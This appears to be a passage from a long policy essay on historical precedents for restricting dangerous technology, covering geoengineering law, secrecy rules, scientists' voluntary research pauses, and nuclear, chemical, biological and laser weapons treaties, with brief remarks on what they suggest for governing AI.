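The UN Security Council can bind every UN member without each state's consent when it acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members. On 28 April 2004, soon after the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's black market in nuclear technology, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state to have and enforce laws that forbid private groups to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.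 States must also guard related materials and control their export.

India and other governments complained that Resolution 1540 let the fifteen members of the Security Council legislate for the whole world. In practice, the Council depends on national parliaments to write the laws, and the results vary widely. A committee reviews states' reports, but the resolution contains no penalty for a state that does little. No state can withdraw, and the Council would have to vote to end the obligations, so a single permanent member could keep them in force with a veto. The resolution also did not restrict governments' own arsenals, which must have made it easier for the permanent members to support. A resolution that limited the leading AI companies would be harder to pass, because the United States and China could each veto it.

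### Geoengineering under three kinds of rule

Governments have tried many legal instruments on climate engineering, or geoengineering, which makes it a convenient field for comparing them. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Ocean fertilization adds iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide.

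The broadest measure is the biodiversity convention's nonbinding 2010 decision on geoengineering. One item of its guidance, which CBD's *Climate Change and Biodiversity* reproduces, is to "ensure" that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place. The word "ensure" may be why people remember the decision as stricter than it is. ETC Group lists the conditions for ending the restriction, which include an adequate scientific basis and a global system of control. In another CBD decision in 2012, the members noted that no such system existed and that they did not agree on where to put one. They later noted that very few governments had reported acting on the guidance, in a text reproduced by InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties.

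The language has since become firmer. In 2024 the members reaffirmed the decision and agreed on a text that "urges Parties" to ensure its implementation, as Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering decision one of a small number of positives* quotes it. The text still doesn't require them to do so, and the United States has never joined the convention. In November 2026 HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition of campaigners, called on governments to uphold the "de facto moratorium" under the convention. That phrase overstates the force of a nonbinding text, though campaigners can still use the text to embarrass a government that ignores it.

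The rules on ocean fertilization are narrower and potentially much stronger. In 2008, members of the London Convention on dumping at sea and its stricter successor, the London Protocol, agreed in a non-binding resolution that research could go ahead under certain conditions but that other fertilization "should not be allowed" (quoted in Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR*, 2025). In 2012, a Canadian company still spread about a hundred tons of iron sulfate in the Pacific, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits.

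The next year the Protocol's members adopted a binding amendment. It would require governments to ban placing material in the sea for any listed geoengineering technique, unless the list allows permits for it. The only technique listed is ocean fertilization, which can be permitted only for research that passes a risk assessment. The amendment's text restricts only listed techniques, which is why members want to add more. *Marine geoengineering*, a guide by the IMO, the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaties, instead describes the list as exceptions to a ban on all marine geoengineering.

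The amendment is not yet in force. Britain was the first state to accept it, in June 2016, according to Marine Link's *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments* (2016). Dixon (2025) reports in *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* that nine states had accepted it by November 2025, and that it needs acceptance by 37 of the 55 members. Three of the nine had joined in the previous year. At that pace the amendment would take effect around 2035. Members are arguing over whether they can amend an amendment that isn't yet in force. Private companies are going ahead with ocean projects, some without permits. In 2023 the members settled for a statement that marine geoengineering other than legitimate research "should be deferred", according to IMO's *LC 45/LP 18* (2023).

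American states have moved faster. Tennessee adopted the first state ban on geoengineering in April 2024 (SRM360, 2025), and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, most of which have failed. The Federation of American Scientists found that legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills in the latest session and that only one became law. Some of the support comes from people who wrongly believe that aircraft vapor trails are secret chemical spraying.

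Hester and Segall think the bans do harm and achieve little, and they propose a permit system instead. Florida has required airports to file monthly reports and opened a website where people can report suspected weather modification, but it has documented no violations. In 68 years under its old licensing law, the state received no applications to modify the weather. Supporters could fairly answer that a preventive ban is supposed to come before the activity, but a permit system can also block a dangerous release. It also gives officials data and lets them distinguish a release of a few pounds of particles from one of a few thousand tons.

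The critics' warning that such laws threaten computer modeling fits some of the failed bills better than the enacted bans. The Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana laws apply only to releases into the air, and Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* classifies Florida's as a ban on implementation, not research. It is less clear whether the bans cover small outdoor experiments, because a prosecutor would have to show that a scientist who released particles to study them meant to change the weather or climate.

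One well-known American experiment, which the treaties had not addressed, was stopped within days under a property lease rather than any of these laws. In 2024 officials in Alameda, California, halted a University of Washington team that was spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, saying the ship's lease did not allow it. The city council then voted against letting the team resume, although the city's own consultants had found no significant health risk.

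### Restricting knowledge

Some governments have tried to control information about a technology as well as the technology itself. The broadest example is the US Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946. It defines "restricted data" as all data on the design of atomic weapons, the production of material for them, or the use of that material to generate energy, except what the government has released. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen classified documents.

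Secrecy rules in the United States face an objection under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance. The main test of the atomic secrecy rule came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, reasoning that a wrong decision against the magazine would injure free speech, but a wrong decision against the government might contribute to nuclear war. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared. No higher court ruled on whether the restriction was constitutional.

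Secrecy orders are a less public way to restrict inventions. Under a 1951 law, if a defense agency finds that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must keep the application secret and withhold the patent. Each order lasts a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely. Several thousand are in force at any time. Inventors can ask for compensation if they comply and can go to prison if they don't. The orders don't cover people who publish without applying for a patent, as most academic scientists do. In 1978 officials imposed an order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it after he and his university protested publicly.

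American "deemed export" rules restrict sharing controlled technical information with foreigners, even in conversation inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows such information to a foreign colleague, regulators treat this as an export to the colleague's country, and the employer may need a licence. The rules exempt permanent residents, published information and fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily share. Many university laboratories could hardly function without the research exemption. Under similar rules for military technology, J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year prison sentence in 2009 for giving Chinese and Iranian students access to data from an Air Force drone project.

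American courts came closest to settling the speech question in cases about encryption, where judges agreed more on whether code is speech than on when the government may restrict it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California agreed with him that the code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 an appeals court in Ohio also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left room for the government to restrict code for national security.

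European courts have also left the law unclear. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence to send a journal his paper on a bird flu virus that he had made transmissible between ferrets. He applied under protest and received the licence. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court later set that ruling aside without deciding whether the requirement was lawful.

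Scher and colleagues would go beyond secrecy and forbid some AI research. Governments already regulate scientific experiments, such as those on human subjects or with dangerous germs. American courts have rarely had to decide whether the First Amendment protects doing research as well as publishing it. The question would be difficult for AI research because so much of it consists of writing and running code.

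## What happened when scientists paused their own research?

Scientists have sometimes stopped their own experiments when no law required it. Biologists paused some work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and on a bird flu virus in 2012. They have also asked one another not to start pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, and not to create "mirror life", which would be made of mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Nearly everyone complied each time, but the pauses had very different results.

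| | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu virus | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | A National Academy of Sciences committee | 39 flu researchers, and later the US government | Summit organizers, scientists and professional societies | 38 scientists |
| What they wanted to stop | Two kinds of experiment | Experiments that help the virus spread between mammals | Pregnancies from edited embryos | The creation of mirror organisms |
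| Who complied | Every laboratory, as far as anyone knows | Every laboratory, as far as anyone knows | Nearly everyone, but not He Jiankui | Everyone so far, though nobody could do it yet |
| What people learned | The risks were lower than they had feared | Safety rules did not settle whether the work was worth the risk | Editing can badly damage an embryo's chromosomes | Nobody has yet found strong evidence that it would be safe |
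| How it ended | Safety guidelines, which NIH soon relaxed | Work resumed in 2013, but a US funding pause and then a funding ban followed | It continues, but companies are preparing to use the technique | It continues, with a US funding ban since 2026 |

### Recombinant DNA

The first successful experiments with recombinant DNA, published in 1972, alarmed some researchers in the field. Most researchers used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. A strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might leave the laboratory inside a worker. In 1973 the organizers of a scientific conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, assembled a committee of eminent colleagues.

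In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumors, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee asked only for caution with other animal DNA, so most of molecular biology could carry on. It also proposed an international meeting early the next year, so scientists did not have to accept an open-ended halt.

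Some researchers thought the hazards were too slight to justify stopping, but Herzog and Parson report that everyone complied. "Everyone" can only refer to researchers whose work was public. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret germ weapons program that later used genetic engineering, and outsiders could not have known whether its scientists respected the pause.

About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975. They decided that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. These precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants still thought a few experiments were too dangerous, including those with DNA from highly infectious organisms. A minority strongly opposed lifting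 the pause at all.

In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines based largely on the Asilomar recommendations. They bound only NIH-funded researchers, but other federal agencies adopted them too, and so did most biotechnology companies, which wanted to avoid the stricter bills then before Congress. NIH had chosen guidelines over formal regulations so that it could act quickly and revise them later. It began doing so within months, because evidence was mounting that the risks were smaller than the scientists at Asilomar had thought. By the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed NIH's advance approval. Herzog and Parson found no hazardous incident in the millions of experiments done by then.

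Residents of university towns also had a part in this story, though scientists often tell it as a triumph of self-government. In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing the same evening that officials released the guidelines. The city suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of local citizens questioned the scientists twice a week through the autumn. In February 1977 the city council adopted an ordinance that went further than NIH, with site inspections and a local biohazards committee. Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the clear rules and the trust they created, though a city with Harvard and MIT might well have prospered anyway.

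The Asilomar meeting has critics on both sides. Aidinoff and Kaiser point out that the participants came almost entirely from the life sciences. The organizers also kept deliberate misuse off the agenda, although some scientists had raised it at the start, and the safety rules did not address people who wanted to make a dangerous organism. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* adds that many participants hoped to keep Congress from legislating. By contrast, Reason's *Another Pointless Human Gene-Editing Moratorium* dismisses the meeting as needless because the feared epidemics never came.

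The criticism that the pause was needless relies on hindsight. The biologists of 1974 did not know how their bacteria would behave, and the pause delayed a small part of their work by about seven months. Their decision to leave out misuse is harder to excuse, given what the Soviet program later did.

### The bird flu pause

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had made the bird flu virus H5N1 able to spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Some critics feared that terrorists would copy the method, and others thought the chance of an accidental release was reason enough not to do the experiments.

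In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers announced a sixty-day pause, which they extended indefinitely in March. In January 2013 they ended it for countries that had approved safety rules, which the United States had not yet done. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government released two new policies that February.

Nobody is known to have broken this pause either, but it failed to calm the critics. The researchers' first stated aim was to explain the benefits of their work to the public, which suggested that they had already decided the work should continue. They also chose when to end the pause, and they ended it before anyone had completed the risk assessment NIH had called for. Only one meeting during the pause included many outsiders. There, a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, said resuming was probably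 more dangerous than waiting.

The flu researchers also had a harder case to make than Berg's committee. Recombinant DNA turned out to be safer than people had feared, and using weakened bacteria made it safer still. The flu experiments were meant to produce a dangerous property, so no test could show that it was absent. Better containment could make a leak less likely, but it could not make a leaked virus less harmful or stop somebody from misusing the published results.

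In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, staff there discovered that they had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. That October, the US government suspended funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and of the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked private laboratories to stop voluntarily. The pause affected only about two dozen experiments, but some researchers complained that it held up routine vaccine work and the response to a MERS outbreak.

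Officials expected the funding pause to last about a year. It lasted until December 2017, when the health department began to review risky proposals case by case. The reviewers saw only a handful of projects over the next few years, and critics objected that the reviewers worked largely in secret. The COVID-19 pandemic made the subject much more political, because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan.

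The Biden administration wrote broader rules in May 2024, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes them as narrower than an earlier proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, they were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Donald Trump signed an order on 5 May that called for a replacement within 120 days. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. Meanwhile, NIH had paused projects that might fall under the order.

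The replacement policy, issued on 20 July 2026, bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society (United States Government, 2026). The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist drugs, and recreating an extinct one. An independent panel must review borderline projects. Researchers who fail to report forbidden work can lose federal money for up to five years. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but it has no end date, so the pause has become a prohibition on funding.

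The prohibition covers all pathogens, whereas earlier rules relied on lists. It does not directly forbid privately funded work; according to the policy, doing so would require a new law. It also exempts purely computational research, including the design of new organisms, unless a foreign institution or country "of concern" is involved.

Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules, is uneasy about the policy's wording. He says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the possible results "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. There is some evidence that the policy overreaches. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*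 (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, counts 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept such projects on hold until the agency issued detailed guidance, which was due in mid-November.

The flu researchers had hoped to keep control of the rules, but fourteen years later their field faces a much wider restriction. A more open process in 2012 might have earned them more trust, though that trust probably wouldn't have survived the politics of the pandemic.

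### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR, a technique that scientists developed in 2012, made it much easier to alter DNA at a chosen point. In March 2015, a group that included Berg and another Asilomar organizer, David Baltimore, published an article in the journal *Science* urging scientists not to use it to make heritable changes in patients. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the article, thought the discussion was a little exaggerated. According to *Reason*, he believed existing rules and uncertainties were enough to stop "responsible scientists" from producing altered babies.

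That December, the American, British and Chinese science academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organizers declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Laboratory research could continue. The organizers did not specify who would decide when these two conditions had been met. In 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight, and at least one scientist took this as encouragement.

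In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born the next year. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already safely prevent transmission to a child, so the girls had no medical need for the procedure. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none had publicly raised the alarm.

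Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade what He Jiankui did, but they carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practicing medicine illegally. China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. He was out of prison by 2022. The scientists' request had not stopped him, and the state could punish him only under a law written for other purposes.

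In March 2019, eighteen people called for a global moratorium with more definite terms than the summit's statement. No country would allow clinical use for a fixed period of perhaps five years. After that, each government could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries and established broad agreement at home. Governments never adopted the plan. But when the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that year that he wanted to edit embryos, his health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead.

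Later research strengthened the safety case against editing embryos. In 2020 a team at Columbia University found that cutting an embryo's DNA with CRISPR could cause the loss of all or a large part of a chromosome. In May 2025 three organizations that represent researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Their members mostly treat patients by editing cells that are not passed on to children, so they had little to lose from a moratorium, and another scandal could damage their field.

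In 2025 at least three American startups, Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, were working toward heritable editing. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would not proceed unless its research showed the technique to be safe. The budget rider on the Food and Drug Administration blocks such trials in the United States, but a company can look for a country with looser rules.

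### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

Some scientists used to find creating mirror life an exciting goal. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a February 2019 meeting where about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists picked mirror bacteria as a promising idea for the US National Science Foundation to support. The foundation awarded a $3 million grant that year. Two researchers who had hoped to help create mirror life, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, have since changed their minds, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

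Both were among the 38 scientists who published a warning in *Science* in December 2024. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argue in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. It could still grow, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. In the worst case, it would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

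Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even weakened ones, unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe. They did not trust safeguards, because someone could fairly easily remove the weaknesses from a weakened mirror bacterium once it existed. They also wanted to stop people from making the main precursors, such as a complete mirror genome. They asked for no new limits on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

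Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, disputes the analysis. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he said that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and was unlikely to survive well. Researchers can't settle this by experiment without making the organism they are worried about, although they can safely test how immune systems respond to single mirror molecules.

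Scientists also disagree over which research to restrict. British experts at a roundtable summarized by the UK government (2025) wanted rules to distinguish mirror molecules from anything that can reproduce itself, so that useful research could continue. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that would assemble mirror proteins, is a difficult case because it could make drug research much cheaper but would also be a large step toward a living mirror cell.

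The warning has been well received so far. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have ruled out funding attempts to create mirror life, and that the scientists behind the warning believe nobody is now trying. A US nonprofit and a Chinese arms control association jointly declared that such organisms "should never be created", according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026). The World Health Organization and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers have also described the risks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose four leaders include the head of a Chinese research institute, is drafting recommendations for governments.

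The strongest official measure is the American policy of July 2026, which includes the creation of mirror organisms in its funding ban. The policy does not mention mirror genomes or other precursors, and it does not restrict privately funded research.

Scientists' restraint on mirror life has not faced a real test. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that the technology is ten to thirty years away, so scientists are giving up a distant possibility rather than a working method. They also lose little, since chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

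### Why nearly everyone complied

In each case only a small number of laboratories could do the work, and most depended on the same few public funders and journals. A scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the result or winning another grant. Academic scientists also need to publish to get credit, so their colleagues could expect to learn of most violations without inspections.

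Scientists gave up fairly little by joining the pauses. Berg's committee did not restrict most experiments, and the flu researchers could study their virus in other ways. Since everyone stopped together, nobody fell behind a rival. Many participants also believed that a pause would spare them a harsher law.

Commercial interest made compliance harder. There was no recombinant DNA industry in 1974, but by 1977 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet approved, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. Their competitors at the new company Genentech built the insulin genes from chemicals, which largely kept them outside the guidelines. The startups that want to edit embryos depend even less on public funders. Harvard International Review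 describes a similar difference in AI, where most developers work for competing companies.

Even a small academic field may not comply with a pause if its members fear a hostile government. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission, to avoid helping Nazi Germany build a bomb. Some refused, and he could not force them. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount that Soviet physicists took the growing scarcity of American fission papers as a sign of a weapons project and pressed their own government harder to start one.

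## When have states banned a weapon, and did they comply?

The physicists who kept quiet about fission did not prevent the bomb, and after Hiroshima governments took up the problem. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission to find a way to eliminate atomic weapons, but the commission failed. States have since banned several other kinds of weapon. Compliance has ranged from nearly perfect to large-scale violation through a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people.

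### The Baruch Plan

The American proposal to the commission began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee doubted that inspections would work if every country ran its own uranium plants. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors would have to guess what the owners intended. The committee suggested that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. An inspector who found a nationally owned enrichment plant would then know that it was illegal.

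Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the few it had, but only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also refused to give up the veto. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

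The order of steps was a large part of the problem. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign surveyors and abandon its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm in return for a promise. Neither government did much to reassure the other. The Americans exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks, and the Soviets had been spying on the American project for years.

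Some of Baruch's critics thought he had spoiled the offer by attacking the veto. His insistence on this point was strange, because a veto could hardly have protected a country caught building atomic bombs from the others' reaction. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and different wording probably wouldn't have persuaded him to stop.

### Test bans and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

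Later negotiators pursued a narrower goal, an end to nuclear testing. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and people in many countries began to demand that testing stop. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. This was what Herzog and Parson call a bargaining moratorium, and it had no signed text or inspectors.

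The informal pause in nuclear testing held for almost three years. President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but it did not test. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with a long series of explosions that it must have been preparing for months. One of them, at about 50 megatons, is still the largest ever. Many American officials concluded that an informal pause favors whichever side secretly prepares to end it. The criticism is fair, but the three governments had still gone without testing for most of the period.

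The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Countries could check each other's compliance from a distance, using aircraft that sampled the air for radioactive debris and, later, satellites. The treaty left out underground tests because seismometers could not reliably distinguish small ones from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three a year on its territory, and the United States wanted seven.

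After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested only underground, though some of these tests leaked radioactive gas. Fallout dropped sharply, but the arms race continued, and the two superpowers exploded more than a thousand further devices. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

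A 1996 treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions and has a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected even North Korea's first, very small test in 2006. The treaty has never taken effect because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. The nine include the United States, China and, since it withdrew its ratification in 2023, Russia. Yet each of the major powers adopted its own moratorium in the 1990s, and from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have tested. These pauses have lasted much longer than the 1958 moratorium, probably because governments with large, well-tested arsenals had less to learn from another explosion. They also have much better reason to think they would detect cheating.

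The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the inequality that Gromyko had objected to. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, and in return could get help with civilian nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare each country's records of its nuclear material with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it.

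At first, inspectors looked mainly at what governments had declared. Iraq exploited this in the 1980s by building a secret weapons program, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited, and outsiders learned its true size only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then wrote a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, but each country chooses whether to accept it. North Korea used its membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to obtain technology, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

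In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because countries such as West Germany and Japan also relied on American promises to defend them, and many governments never wanted a bomb. But the treaty did give countries considering a bomb some assurance that their neighbors were not building one. South Africa dismantled six finished weapons before joining in 1991.

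### Germ weapons and poison gas

A 1925 protocol prohibited using chemical and biological weapons in war, but many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and all of them could keep stockpiles. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also banned developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It defines these by purpose, as germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. This wording covers organisms that did not yet exist, which a list could not have done. It also means that an inspector who found anthrax in a fermenter would have to decide whether it was for making vaccines.

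The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments knew they could not verify compliance, but they thought germ weapons had little military use for countries that had nuclear weapons, so they expected to lose little if someone cheated.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it broke the treaty on a huge scale. Soon after signing, it created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization that prepared plague, anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons. At its height the whole program employed perhaps 60,000 people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people who lived or worked downwind. Soviet officials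 blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. They learned how large the program was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

The lack of inspections may not explain all of this, because inspectors might have missed some violations. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a single vial and destroy it quickly. But Biopreparat had dozens of sites, and a program that size would have been much harder to hide from inspectors. The treaty's members spent six years negotiating an inspection agreement, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets.

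Unlike the earlier treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical plants, because many of the ingredients of nerve gas have civilian uses. The treaty sorts chemicals into lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them, and the strictness of inspection depends on the list. Chemical companies helped negotiators design the inspections to protect trade secrets. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so.

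By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, 26 years after the treaty took effect. No other treaty has verifiably eliminated declared arsenals of a whole class of weapons on this scale. The OPCW's finding does not cover any stockpiles that members failed to declare.

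In August 2013, Syrian forces fired rockets filled with sarin, a nerve gas, into suburbs of Damascus, killing hundreds of people and perhaps more than 1,400. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined within weeks, under threat of American air strikes and through a deal between the United States and Russia. An international operation removed and destroyed the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared, but Syria had kept others back. Investigators found that its forces dropped chlorine on towns in 2014 and 2015 and used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Chlorine was especially difficult to control because every country needs it to treat water.

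Russia used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end the investigation that had assigned blame. The OPCW's members then voted, over Russian objections, to let the organization name perpetrators itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither measure made Syria give up its remaining weapons, and inspectors got proper access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024. Verification worked well on governments that meant to disarm, but in Syria it produced good evidence that the other members had to decide whether to act on.

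### Blinding lasers

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty, lets members add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. In October 1995 they adopted one on blinding lasers. It prohibits members from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind people who are looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses, and from supplying such weapons to anyone. It does not forbid making or keeping them, and it does not provide for inspections.

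When states banned blinding lasers, the weapons existed but no army had deployed them widely. People often cite this as a ban on a weapon that no army had used, which is nearly right. A Chinese state company had begun to advertise a portable laser that could injure eyes more than a kilometer away. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser, officially for disrupting optical sights, but canceled the purchase the month that members adopted the protocol.

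States seem to have complied with the protocol. Nobody has confirmed that any army has used a laser built to blind people permanently, although aircrews have reported eye injuries from lasers of uncertain origin. By May 2026 the protocol had 111 parties, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. But a ban is easy to comply with when states have little interest in using the weapon, so the reasons they complied matter more than the fact that they did.

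Governments may have given up blinding lasers so easily partly because the weapons were not very useful. An army that can see an enemy soldier well enough to aim a laser can usually shoot him. But this doesn't explain why governments wrote a treaty, or why two large armies had spent money on such lasers.

Another explanation for the ban on blinding lasers is that people found them horrifying, though horror alone had not been enough to ban other weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, held meetings of experts from 1989 and published detailed accounts of what sudden blindness does to a person. Human Rights Watch exposed American laser projects in 1995. Their work probably put the subject on the agenda. But in 1980, many people were at least as horrified by napalm. Armies valued incendiary weapons, so the protocol on them in the Convention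 on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) only limits where and how armies may use them. Landmines had caused far more suffering than lasers, yet the CCW members who banned blinding lasers couldn't agree to ban mines.

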